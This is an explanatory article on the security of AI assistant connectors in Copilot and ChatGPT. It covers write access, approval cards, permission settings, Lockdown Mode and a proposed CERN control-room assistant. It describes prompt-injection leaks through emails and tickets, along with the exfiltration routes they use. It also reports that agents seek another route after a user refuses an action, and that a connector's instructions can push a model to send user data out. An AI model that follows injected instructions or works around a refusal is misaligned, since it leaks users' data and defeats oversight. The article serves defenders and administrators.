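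"Read-only" therefore has to describe the whole assistant, though companies often apply it to a single connection. PromptArmor recommends judging connectors by their cumulative effect and gives an example with two common ones. An assistant can read a company's internal articles in Confluence, and can read and answer customers' tickets in Zendesk. A customer files a ticket containing a prompt injection, which makes the assistant copy a confidential article into its reply. A reviewer who checked each connector separately would probably approve Confluence because it is read-only, and would see Zendesk as a support tool that answers customers.

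An administrator can make one list of the private data the assistant can read and another of the places it can send anything, which is less tedious than examining every pair of connectors. Data from any entry on the first list might end up at any entry on the second.

Even these lists can miss a connection between agents. Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* that Mac's leak came after agents shared one cloud computer. An agent with no bank connection might find what another agent had read on a shared machine, so the lists should cover everything that shares a computer.

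### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) published *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* on 16 June 2025, five days after the EchoLeak advisory. The "lethal trifecta" is his name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. In the Zendesk example, the internal article is the private data, the customer's ticket is the untrusted content, and the reply is the external communication.

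An accidental leak requires only private data and a way for it to reach the wrong person. At Evil Martians, that route was the chat answer itself, because Ocean could read more than the employee asking the question was entitled to see. Untrusted content lets an outsider cause a leak deliberately.

| Case | Private data | Way out | Outsider's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A company's emails and files | A web request, relayed by Teams | In an email |
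| ShadowLeak | A Gmail inbox | The address of a web page | In an email |
| Evil Martians' Ocean | Peer-review feedback and scores | The answer in the chat | None |
| Mac's Grok Bot | Bank balances and spending | A Slack message | None reported |
| PromptArmor's support example | Internal articles | A reply to a ticket | In a ticket |

Making every tool read-only would have prevented the last two leaks, because the assistant could not have posted in Slack or answered the ticket. It would not have prevented the first three, in which the data left through a web request or the chat itself.

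An assistant with read-only access can still read both private data and untrusted content, often through the same connector. An inbox, for example, contains the owner's private information and messages from anyone who knows the address. PromptArmor finds the same mixture in calendars, shared files and code repositories, where outsiders can add invitations, comments or bug reports.

That leaves the ability to communicate, and read-only access removes only part of it. It blocks sending an email, posting a message or editing a page that outsiders can see, but it still allows web searches, page fetches and images that load automatically. If an assistant can reach outsiders only in these ways, making it read-only removes none of the three parts. The same is true if its builders restrict one connector, such as the link to a bank, but leave another able to post.

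Read-only access can protect confidentiality in a narrower setting, where the assistant has no web access, its chat window loads nothing from outside, none of its tools sends data to a third party, and it can read only what its user is already allowed to see. A malicious email may still distort a read-only assistant's answers in this setting, but the assistant has no way to pass on what it reads. The user would have to do that, perhaps by pasting an answer into a message.

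Most assistants are more connected than this, so the builder has to choose which part of the trifecta to give up. Private data is usually the reason for having the assistant, and it is hard to keep strangers' text out of an inbox, so restricting how data can leave is often the most practical choice. The restriction can be temporary. Following David C's rule about dropping privileges, an assistant could lose its web access once it has opened a stranger's email and get it back in a new conversation.

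That works only if the new conversation keeps nothing from the old one. PromptArmor warns that memory features can carry sensitive material from one session into later ones. An assistant could read a bank statement on Monday, when it has no way to send it anywhere, and still have the balance in its memory on Tuesday, when it opens a web page.

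## Microsoft 365 Copilot: from read-only connectors to write access in 2026

At the start of 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that EchoLeak targeted, had a new kind of connector that could only read data. By November, these connectors could also create, change and delete records in other companies' software.

Federated connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot query an outside service when a user asks a question, using MCP and the user's own login. Microsoft's older synced connectors instead copy an organisation's data into a search index in advance. Live queries suit data that changes quickly or that an organisation doesn't want to copy.

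### From preview to write access

Microsoft planned a preview for November 2025, postponed it to January, and began it on 9 February 2026, according to the change history in cloudscout.one's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The preview let Copilot fetch and read information from services such as Notion, Canva and HubSpot. In April, Microsoft's *Connectors overview* described federated connectors as able to search and fetch content but not write data back.

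The general release began reaching administrators on 20 April and was due to reach all users by late May, according to itelio's copy of Microsoft's notice, *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft turned its own connectors on by default after a week in which only administrators could see them. Bhatia (2026) announced the release on 5 May in *Federated Copilot connectors*, where all the examples were lookups, such as a sales manager checking open deals.

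Other companies could submit connectors to Microsoft's gallery. In June, Microsoft told them that it enabled only tools that search and fetch, and that each tool had to carry the `readOnlyHint` label. Microsoft also asked for a test account and reviewed every submission before listing it. Organisations that built their own connectors also had to supply read-only tools, according to Microsoft's *Set up custom federated connectors*.

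During these months, the read-only restriction applied to Copilot's federated connectors. Organisations could still extend Copilot with plugins and other kinds of connector that reset passwords or created tickets. Microsoft lifted the restriction in the autumn.

KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data* reports that Microsoft notified administrators on 21 September that write actions would start rolling out in early October and reach everyone by the end of that month. On 9 November, Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* announced general availability in Copilot Chat and in Cowork, which can carry out tasks on a schedule. The feature also appeared in release notes dated 1 December. Because these official dates differ, an administrator can't tell from public documents when a particular organisation received the feature.

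Microsoft also told administrators in its September notice that they did not need to do anything to receive the feature. Someone who had approved a connector in May, when it was read-only, did not have to approve it again when it gained the ability to delete. This resembles the problem of outdated approvals that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners had warned about.

A connector's tools can also change later. Microsoft used to package a fixed list of tools with each connector, so a publisher had to resubmit the connector to add one. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors* describes a change planned for July 2026, under which Copilot gets the current list from the publisher's server while it runs. Microsoft automatically screens new and altered tools before users get them, but administrators have no separate switch for dynamic discovery.

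### What Microsoft says users gain

Microsoft argues that write access lets people finish a job where they started it. With a read-only connector, Copilot could summarise a meeting, but somebody then had to open another program and type in the results.

One of its examples uses Jira, a program for tracking work. A user asks Copilot to read the transcript of a product review and create a Jira item, with acceptance criteria, for each feature the attendees agreed on. People often put off this tedious work, and someone who attended the meeting can check the result fairly easily.

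Another example uses iManage, which stores legal documents. The user asks Copilot to draft a statement of work under an existing agreement between two companies, save it in the same file, and mark any missing fees and dates "To be confirmed". The prompt also tells Copilot to leave the original agreement unchanged. This instruction is sensible, but like Lemkin's code freeze, it doesn't prevent Copilot from altering the agreement if the connector has a suitable tool, the user has permission to edit the document, and nothing requires Copilot to ask first.

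These advertisements don't measure time saved, but they describe ordinary office chores, and a read-only assistant leaves the last step of each to the user.

### One write, step by step

In the Jira example, Copilot reads the transcript and the model proposes a tool call for the first feature. Copilot doesn't send the call yet. It displays an approval card with the name of the tool, the name of the connector and the details it is about to send. With invented details, the card would contain something like this:

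```text
Copilot wants to use create_issue from Atlassian Rovo

  project:      Mobile
  title:        Offline mode
  description:  Users can read saved articles without a connection

[Allow once] [Allow for conversation] [Always allow] [Cancel]
```

The four buttons differ in what happens the next time Copilot wants to use the same tool.

| Choice | This call | Later in the same conversation | In a new conversation |
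|---|---|---|---|
| Allow once | Runs | Copilot asks again | Copilot asks again |
| Allow for conversation | Runs | Runs without asking | Copilot asks again |
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without asking | Runs without asking |
| Cancel | Does not run | Copilot asks again | Copilot asks again |

If the user allows the call, Copilot sends it to Jira under that user's login. Jira applies the user's permissions, so Copilot can't create an item in a project where the user couldn't. This avoids the service-account problem from Ana's shop.

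Copilot can have broad access even when it is limited to the user's own permissions. A bookkeeper may need the right to delete invoices for the two or three times a year when one is wrong. If the accounting connector includes a tool for deleting invoices, Copilot can use that right to delete any invoice on any day.

By default, Copilot runs read tools without showing an approval card, while tools that write, update or delete start at "Needs approval". This reduces the number of cards, but it also lets a malicious email make Copilot look things up without the user seeing one.

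If a publisher adds a write tool or changes an existing one, Copilot returns that tool to "Needs approval", even if the user had chosen "Always allow". This is a good rule, particularly now that tool lists can change while Copilot is running. But it applies only to changes that Microsoft detects, and a publisher could alter the code on its own server while keeping the tool's name, description and arguments the same.

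Researcher, a Copilot agent that gathers material for reports, uses the same connectors but remains read-only. The restriction is sensible there because research involves reading a lot of text by strangers and rarely requires changing a record.

### Who can stop a write

Users can stop seeing cards by clicking "Always allow", which applies to the tool regardless of the arguments the model later passes to it. Someone who clicks it while correcting a typo in one Jira item may be allowing Copilot to edit any field of any item they can edit. They can reverse the choice in Copilot's settings, but they have to remember making it.

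Microsoft's pages differ on whether users must approve every action. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) compared them on 3 December. The release notes say each action "requires explicit user confirmation", while the documentation explains how users can turn confirmation off for a tool. The November announcement also mentions "Always allow", so the documentation is almost certainly right and the release note overstates the requirement.

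Administrators have limited control over write access. KBY Technologies quotes Microsoft's statement that write tools "are part of the connector and aren't enabled separately". Administrators can turn a connector off, limit it to certain people, or block whole classes of publisher. In *Copilot Cowork Governance*, Heil (2026) found no documented administrator setting that would force approval or disable "Always allow".

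Xcelcor found no switch that turns off only a connector's write access, but KBY Technologies and Heil both report that Microsoft lists blocking for individual tools in another part of the admin center. If that works for these connectors, an administrator could make one read-only by blocking each write tool and leaving the read tools on. KBY Technologies nevertheless concludes that the card and the user's permissions are the only limits on writes, which is hard to reconcile with its own list of controls.

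Administrators need to know which write tools a connector has before they can block them, and Microsoft's pages are also inconsistent about whether they can see a list. In its September notice, Microsoft promised a list of tools on each connector's details page. In early December, its documentation still marked that view "Coming soon" and warned that some connectors would not have it. Where the list exists, it shows only the tools available to the account the administrator signs in with, so an administrator using an account with few permissions could miss some write tools.

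Organisations using Claude have a more direct option. They can switch a connector's write and delete tools to a third setting, "Blocked", which Anthropic tells administrators will keep the connector read-only.

Heil considers permissions in the outside service the most important control on Copilot's writes. They are also the most dependable, because Jira or Notion will enforce them whatever the user clicks in Copilot. But if an administrator removes a person's right to delete records to restrain Copilot, that person cannot delete them by hand either.

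"Always allow" also lasts longer for outside services than for Microsoft's own. It persists for connectors, but Heil says it expires when the conversation ends for emails, Teams posts and Office edits made by Cowork. A user might therefore have to approve an email to a colleague in each new conversation, while Copilot could update the customer database without asking again.

The difference matters most for tasks that run while the user is away. Cowork can start a task on a schedule or when an email or Teams message arrives. Heil reports that such a task asks before changing a shared system, unless the user authorised the action when setting up the task or has a saved login and "Always allow" for the tool. In those cases nobody sees a card, so if a stranger's email can start the task, the stranger can attempt a prompt injection on an unsupervised assistant with write access.

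### Whether people read the cards

Even when a card appears, it protects the user only if the user reads it. The best measurements come from coding agents, which ask for approval constantly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue among users of Claude Code, its coding agent, who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber took this as a sign that human review was not working. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

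Users could approve commands at these rates without being careless. If 97 of every 100 proposed commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A better test of attention is to give people dangerous commands and count how many they stop.

Anthropic ran such a test. According to the website Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier, which judges commands without asking the user, blocked 937 of them (89%). *Approval is not oversight* (2026), from Unless, describes the 1,053 as paid testers rather than commands. Both descriptions would fit if each tester saw one dangerous command.

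Fatigue explains only part of the failure. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh reviewers let most of them through. Some may already have had a habit of approving prompts, and others may not have understood what the commands would do. Based on these figures, showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make them good reviewers.

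Anthropic seems to have had a commercial reason to publish such a poor number, although Unless argues that it had less reason than any other company. Anthropic published the number while making auto mode, which relies on the classifier, the default for most of its subscription plans, and it advertises that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The test is still much more informative than the approval rate, but Anthropic both ran the test and sells the alternative.

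People did better in an experiment with no connection to Anthropic. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about a third of the threats. However, players knew they were being tested, and about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a real user would meet. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some did so by blocking nearly everything, and only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

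*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how risky automatic approval is overall, but it shows that people use the setting and sometimes regret it.

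Users may click "Always allow" without having come to trust a tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that "always allow" settings relieve fatigue by quietly widening what the agent can do unsupervised. KBY Technologies expects most Copilot users to choose the setting within a week, but this is a guess.

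### Prompts that people do read

Defenders of approval prompts can answer that Claude Code's users were reviewing the wrong things. A developer who sees the command `python3 setup.py` can't tell what it will do without opening the file, so it is unsurprising that people approve such commands without checking them.

Hyrax reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. It infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single commands by reflex. Users often reject a plan just because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions. However, they have to read the plan to know that they want something different.

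Players of Wauters' game were also much better at catching obvious threats than threats overall. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They had been warned and were alert, so a tired office worker would probably do worse.

Copilot's cards have some advantages over the prompts in Anthropic's test, so the 13.6% figure may be too pessimistic for Copilot. A card for creating a Jira item called "Offline mode" is easier to understand than a line of code, and the user probably knows whether people in the meeting agreed to it. Reads don't trigger cards, so someone who asks Copilot for an occasional change will also see far fewer cards than a programmer sees prompts in Claude Code.

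The advantage shrinks when the work is repetitive. If attendees agreed on twelve features in the meeting and Copilot makes a separate call for each, the user sees twelve similar cards, and "Allow for conversation" is an obvious way to skip the rest. By the ninth card, few people would notice that Copilot had misread the transcript and added a feature the attendees had rejected.

A card also shows one call at a time, which can hide the combined effect of several calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes approval screens that show only an action's arguments from those that also show the relevant policy and what the agent has done so far. Copilot's card, as Microsoft describes it, shows only the arguments. Copying a customer list into a new Notion page might look harmless on its card, and so might sharing that page later, unless the second card showed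 what the page contained.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another route when a user refuses permission, so a user who cancels a deletion may next see a confirmation card for an update that empties the record. The study recommends that permission prompts indicate whether an action can be undone. In Copilot, this would help people focus on deletions and on messages that leave the company.

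*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines an alternative to asking every time or never asking, in which users write rules in advance and the agent asks only when the rules don't settle a question. A Copilot user might permanently allow new Jira items in one project but require a confirmation card for every deletion. "Always allow" can't express the first rule because it covers the tool in every project.

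One of Microsoft's examples comes close to approval by plan. It involves G2, a software review site where a company can pay for a campaign to collect reviews. The user asks Copilot to check the funding and present the complete setup for approval, and adds, "Don't create it yet." The user can then judge the whole campaign at once, a kind of review that people seem to do well. Copilot might not follow the instruction to wait, so the user still needs to keep the G2 tool at "Needs approval."

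## ChatGPT: separate switches for reading and writing

For many apps, as OpenAI calls connectors, ChatGPT administrators have a single switch that turns off an app's writes and leaves its reads on. Microsoft gave Copilot administrators no such switch. A separate setting determines when ChatGPT has to ask before using an app.

### How write access arrived

OpenAI first connected ChatGPT to outside services in 2023, through plugins and then through custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. A custom GPT could call outside software through "actions". If the developer flagged an action as consequential, ChatGPT asked the user for permission every time, with no option to always allow it. If the developer left the flag out, ChatGPT treated GET requests as harmless and all others as consequential, the same unreliable convention that many later connectors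 relied on.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), connectors followed on 4 June 2025 as a beta that let ChatGPT look things up in Google Drive, SharePoint, Dropbox and Box. Most of the connectors OpenAI added that year could only read data. On 17 October it let organisations build their own MCP connectors that could also write. Three weeks later, it let administrators choose which of a custom connector's actions to enable, so they could allow reads but not writes.

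On 13 March 2026, ChatGPT gained write actions for Google's and Microsoft's apps, which let it draft emails in Outlook, create documents and spreadsheets, and set up meetings. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, these actions stayed off until an administrator enabled them, whereas Microsoft gave Copilot's connectors write access that autumn without requiring any action from administrators. The defaults give less protection to smaller companies on the ChatGPT Business plan. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, apps are on by default for that plan, and so are the actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides.

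### Who, what and when

Suppose Ana's shop buys ChatGPT Enterprise for its staff and connects Outlook. Its administrator has three decisions to make, each with its own control.

Role access determines who can use the app. The shop might give Outlook only to the support team. The "Actions" setting determines what the app can do. The administrator can tick all read actions or all write actions, or open either list and choose individual ones. For example, the administrator might let ChatGPT search mail and write drafts but not send anything. The "Permissions" setting determines when ChatGPT must ask the user before taking an enabled action.

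Switching an action off protects the shop much more than requiring permission for it, because an employee may approve a card without reading it.

Some apps don't have the "Actions" control, so an administrator can decide only who gets the app, with all its actions. Other apps have no write actions. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released a plugin for the hospital records system Epic that can read patients' charts but not change them.

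Switching off an action in ChatGPT does not withdraw the access that Google or Microsoft has granted. OpenAI's credential may still be able to write, so the limit depends on OpenAI's software. For the Microsoft apps, OpenAI lists which ChatGPT actions need each Microsoft permission, and an administrator who disables all of those actions can then remove the permission from the request. This is tedious because one permission can serve several apps, and the organisation may also have to revoke older grants in Microsoft's settings. Once the permission is gone, Microsoft will reject any write that needs it, regardless of the settings in ChatGPT.

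The "Permissions" setting also covers only ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Organisations can build Workspace Agents for recurring work, and each agent's builder decides which actions it can take and when it asks for approval. Since 29 September 2026, teams on the Enterprise plan have also been able to share one connected account for recurring tasks, so colleagues don't each have to log in. The task can do whatever that account can do, which creates the same service-account problem as in the shop's database. A colleague could edit the instructions of a task that has more permissions than they do.

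### From "Always ask" to "Allow all actions"

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels.

| Level | When ChatGPT reads | When ChatGPT changes something |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Doesn't ask | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Doesn't ask if the risk is low | Doesn't ask if the risk is low; otherwise it may ask or refuse |
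| Allow all actions | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask, if the app supports the action |

ChatGPT uses "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user or an administrator chooses another setting. This default is looser than Copilot's, which requires approval for every write tool until the user changes the setting.

OpenAI has not published a list of low-risk writes. Its examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message or comment, creating or editing a file, changing who can see something, and buying something. These cover most of the changes anyone would ask an assistant to make, so users have to learn which writes count as low-risk by noticing when ChatGPT asks for approval.

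"Allow all actions" is harder to choose by accident because the standard menus for a whole account or workspace don't offer it, though it may be available for an individual app or connected account. In an earlier version of OpenAI's administrator page, the most permissive level had a clearer name, "Never ask".

OpenAI restricts the "Always allow" button on approval cards more than Microsoft does. It offers the button only for some personal accounts, and never for actions that need additional safety review. A Copilot user can override the administrator's decision by switching off future cards, but an employee in a managed ChatGPT workspace can't.

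This strictness annoys people who make many small changes. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user who keeps a list of software tasks in Notion complains about having to confirm every update to fields such as "Status" and "Sprint". The user approves all of them, and asks for ways to allow one kind of action permanently, only in chosen databases, or for the next 30 minutes. These requests are sensible, because each would remove many confirmations while giving ChatGPT much less freedom than "Allow all actions".

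### Whether every write needs confirmation

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), published in June for customers who need to assess the product, could easily give organisations the wrong idea about confirmations. OpenAI wrote that for external write actions, ChatGPT "requires user confirmation before execution." It also wrote that write operations in custom MCP apps "are designed to always require explicit user confirmation."

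The same whitepaper later says that administrators can have ChatGPT ask only before important or sensitive actions, or can allow broader use of apps. Both choices permit some writes without confirmation. OpenAI's newer help page, *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, no longer promises confirmation for custom apps either. It says ChatGPT "may ask for confirmation", depending on the app's permissions, the context and the possible impact, and may block especially risky actions without giving the user a choice.

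OpenAI introduced the current app permissions system on 8 June 2026, the same month as the whitepaper, so the whitepaper's stricter sentences may describe the previous system. The help pages are the better guide because they are newer and match the available settings. An organisation that wants the whitepaper's rule has to select "Allow read actions" itself. "Always ask" is stricter, and would also let users stop a lookup triggered by a malicious email.

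Some ChatGPT plugins now let adults with US accounts carry out financial transactions. OpenAI warns in *Connected apps in ChatGPT* that neither a user's approval nor a message from ChatGPT proves that the provider completed the transaction. Users have to check with the bank or broker.

### Limiting what a write can contain

OpenAI lets Enterprise administrators set parameter constraints, which are rules about the arguments that the model can pass to a tool. Administrators can use them to allow the emails that many jobs need without allowing every email.

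In OpenAI's main example, an organisation restricts the `to` field of a `send_email` tool to addresses in an approved domain. For the shop, the rule would work like this:

```text
Rule:      send_email runs only if "to" ends in @shop.example

Proposed:  send_email(to: "lena@shop.example", ...)       runs
Proposed:  send_email(to: "lena@shop-example.net", ...)   blocked
```

The second address belongs to an attacker who has registered a similar domain. An employee might miss the difference on an approval card, but software that compares the text will catch it. The rule also applies no matter how the attacker persuaded the model to propose the email.

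OpenAI tells the model about the constraints in advance. If an employee asks ChatGPT to email someone outside the company, it can explain the limit and suggest an alternative instead of trying a call that would fail.

Constraints can apply to reads as well. An administrator could let ChatGPT search only messages from approved senders, which would keep most strangers' instructions away from the model. OpenAI's example for GitHub limits the tool `fetch_issue` to repositories that match this pattern:

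```text
^openai\/.*
```

The caret means the repository's full name must begin with the text that follows, and the slash marks the end of the organisation's name. Without the slash, the pattern would also match repositories under an account called `openai-fans`. Administrators who write their own patterns need to test them for gaps like this.

Even a correct rule checks only the fields it covers, so if the email tool also has a field for copies, that field needs its own rule. An approved address might forward its mail to outsiders. A domain rule also doesn't prevent leaks within a company, such as the bank balances that Grok Bot posted to Shane Mac's colleagues, because all the recipients would be on the approved list.

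Constraints work best where the acceptable values are known in advance, as they are for internal mail and file sharing. The shop's support team, however, writes to customers at many different domains, so the rule above would stop ChatGPT from helping with most of the team's email. A single pattern also couldn't have made Meta's assistant send each reset link to the address on file.

### Tools that change after approval

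The list of actions that all these settings apply to may grow within a month. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked the two assistants' connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed in some way.

Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту*, reported the study on 21 July under a misleading headline, which said that a third of connectors had changed their permissions. PromptArmor counted any change, including 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions. The changes that bear most directly on write access were much rarer. Connectors requested 86 new OAuth scopes, 21 connectors that had been entirely read-only (less than 1% of the total) gained tools that could write, and 12 tools went from read-only to able to write.

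Even so, an administrator who had approved the Dropbox or Google Drive connector in May was responsible for quite a different set of tools by July. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24 in six weeks, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. Google Drive's connector gained tools to delete, share and overwrite files.

Changes to descriptions and instructions can matter too, because they can affect what the model does. By the end of June, 283 connectors were adding instructions to the model's context through a field that ChatGPT introduced during the study. One of these connectors was Aleph, whose instructions were to submit feedback whenever a tool gave a poor result. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work. A user who only wanted to look something up might end up sending data to the connector's maker.

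PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors for changes, so it benefits from alarming administrators. It reports that changes rarely come with a notification, but OpenAI did announce some of them. The release notes for 19 June describe new Slack actions, which probably account for part of the growth PromptArmor found in Slack's connector. Still, to catch changes this way, an administrator would have to read every release note and compare it with the apps in use, and few will keep doing that.

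OpenAI's setting for new actions deals with part of the problem. An administrator can choose "Enable all new actions", "Only enable new read actions" or "Disable new actions". If the shop had connected Dropbox in May with only its read actions and chosen the second option, staff would have automatically received new tools for searching files, but new tools for editing or deleting files would have stayed off until the administrator enabled them.

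This setting is easy to overlook because ChatGPT selects it automatically. According to the whitepaper, ticking only the read actions also selects automatic approval for future read actions, while ticking both reads and writes selects it for all future actions. An administrator who lets ChatGPT create Dropbox files may therefore also approve a deletion tool that doesn't exist yet. Anyone who enables writes should change this setting at the same time.

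"Only enable new read actions" has gaps as well. It enables new read actions, which can send data out, and it depends on someone having classified each action correctly. It also covers only new actions, and OpenAI does not explain what happens when an action that an administrator enabled as a read later becomes a write, as 12 tools did in PromptArmor's study.

OpenAI is stricter with custom MCP connectors. When an administrator approves one, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the connector's tools and their inputs. If the developer changes them, ChatGPT ignores the changes until an administrator refreshes the list. The administrator then sees edits to existing actions compared with the old version, and new actions start switched off.

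The snapshot prevents surprises, but it can also break an app. If the developer renames a required input, for instance, ChatGPT keeps sending the old name and the call may fail. ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator, and the error message doesn't prompt the user to, so the app may stay broken until somebody works out why. As in Copilot, a change to the code behind a tool can still go unnoticed.

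### Lockdown Mode

Even with every write action disabled, ChatGPT can still use the searches, page fetches and images that carried data out in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. Lockdown Mode restricts all three. OpenAI released it for Enterprise, Edu, healthcare and teachers' plans on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). The company originally described it as a setting for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users didn't need it.

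With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so an attacker's server never receives a request with private data in the address. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers and does not fetch them from the web. It can't download files to analyse. Users can't approve network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel. Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user, are unavailable. These limits apply whether or not the model recognises an attack.

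With the setting on, users can still upload files, generate images, share conversations and use ChatGPT's memory. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so programmers working in Codex have less protection than the setting's name suggests.

#### Personal and managed accounts

The effect on connected apps depends on the type of account. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, on personal and self-serve Business accounts the setting blocks write actions and live access to outside services where they conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents stop working.

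In a managed workspace, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app. An administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role, assigns people to it, and decides which apps and actions they keep. OpenAI explains that some important work depends on apps. An executive in Lockdown Mode at work might therefore be able to update the customer database through ChatGPT, even though the same person's private account, also in Lockdown Mode, could not read a calendar.

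Lockdown Mode is harder to turn off on managed accounts than on personal ones. Only a workspace owner can remove an employee from the Lockdown Mode role, which blocks live browsing even if another of the employee's roles allows it. A personal user can turn the setting off for a single chat from a menu. People will be most tempted to do this when Lockdown Mode stops them from finishing something, and that chat may contain the data they wanted to protect.

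#### Ranking actions by who can see the result

OpenAI advises administrators on which actions to leave on for people in Lockdown Mode. Its ranking does not simply put reads below writes.

| What ChatGPT does | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|
| Reads from or writes to an untrusted app | High risk |
| Writes to a trusted app where an attacker might see the result | High risk |
| Writes to a trusted app where only trusted people can see the result | Medium risk, above reads |
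| Reads from a trusted app | Medium risk |
| Searches an index that an administrator has set up | Medium risk |

By this ranking, looking something up in an untrusted app is riskier than saving a note that only trusted colleagues can see. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent leaks, because the owner of the untrusted app receives the query. A comment on a public web page and an entry in a private file are both writes, but only the comment could deliver data to a stranger.

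The ranking doesn't measure the damage a write could do to the data itself. Deleting a private file reveals nothing to an attacker, so it could rank as medium risk, although the owner may care more about losing the file than about a leak. An administrator needs to consider both dangers before enabling a write.

Synced connectors, one of the safer ways for ChatGPT to read data, have also largely disappeared. They searched data that OpenAI had copied in advance, so a search sent no live request to another company. Lockdown Mode still allowed them when it reached personal accounts in June, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. But OpenAI retired individual users' synced connections in August and administrators' synced connectors in October. Its help page on Lockdown Mode still includes administrator-managed indexes in the ranking,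 with a warning that they may not be available.

#### What users give up

OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode does not guarantee protection against data leaks. Enabled apps still pose a risk, as do unexpected combinations of features and new methods of attack. Prompt injections can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and make its answers wrong. A lawyer who uploads a contract containing hidden instructions might get a false summary, even if the contract's author never sees the rest of the conversation.

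This protection removes much of ChatGPT's usefulness for current information. Search results may be old or missing, so ChatGPT is a poor tool for checking today's news or flight delays. People who rely on Deep Research have to gather and compare sources themselves. Users with personal accounts also have to move information between programs by hand, for example by uploading a document that ChatGPT could otherwise find in their files.

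How much Lockdown Mode limits a user depends heavily on the task. Someone who mainly uploads documents and asks for summaries or edits would lose very little and could reasonably leave it on all the time. If a user relies on ChatGPT to research companies and record the results in a sales database, they would no longer be able to delegate most of that work unless an administrator had kept the database's actions available.

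## A CERN control-room assistant: the chat advises and the operator presses the button

When ChatGPT or Copilot changes a record, the model makes the tool call, and the user at most approves it. Researchers at Warsaw University of Technology propose an assistant for a control room at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, that would diagnose a fault and recommend a remedy. An operator, not the model, would start the remedy with a button in the control software.

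*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) presents a design and a plan for testing it, but no results.

The ALICE experiment studies collisions between heavy ions. One of its detectors, the Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT), signals to the rest of the experiment when a collision has happened, and ALICE can't collect physics data without it. Operators called shifters watch the equipment around the clock. If some of FIT's channels start producing poor data, the shifter has to work out quickly whether the cause is a passing communication glitch, a wrong setting or broken hardware. The evidence is scattered across alarm panels, logbooks and written procedures.

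In the pilot, the assistant could search the equipment's readings, its alarm history and the documentation, but could not control anything. It would run on an isolated network with no internet connection, which is close to the narrow setting where read-only access also protects confidentiality. FIT's experts would choose the documents it searches and retire or mark the outdated ones. This should keep out bad advice and most text written by strangers.

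The full design includes some automatic writes, because the assistant would alert experts by text message, email or ticket. A mistaken alert might wake an engineer unnecessarily, but it wouldn't reset any hardware.

### Four gates before a command runs

After the pilot, the researchers would add "Quick Commands", buttons in the control panel that each run one pre-approved procedure with limits on its parameters. Their example is resetting a particular group of the detector's electronic boards under conditions known to be safe.

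Suppose the assistant concludes that two boards have stopped communicating and recommends resetting them. CERN's login system first identifies the shifter, and the control software shows the reset button only if the shifter's role allows them to use it.

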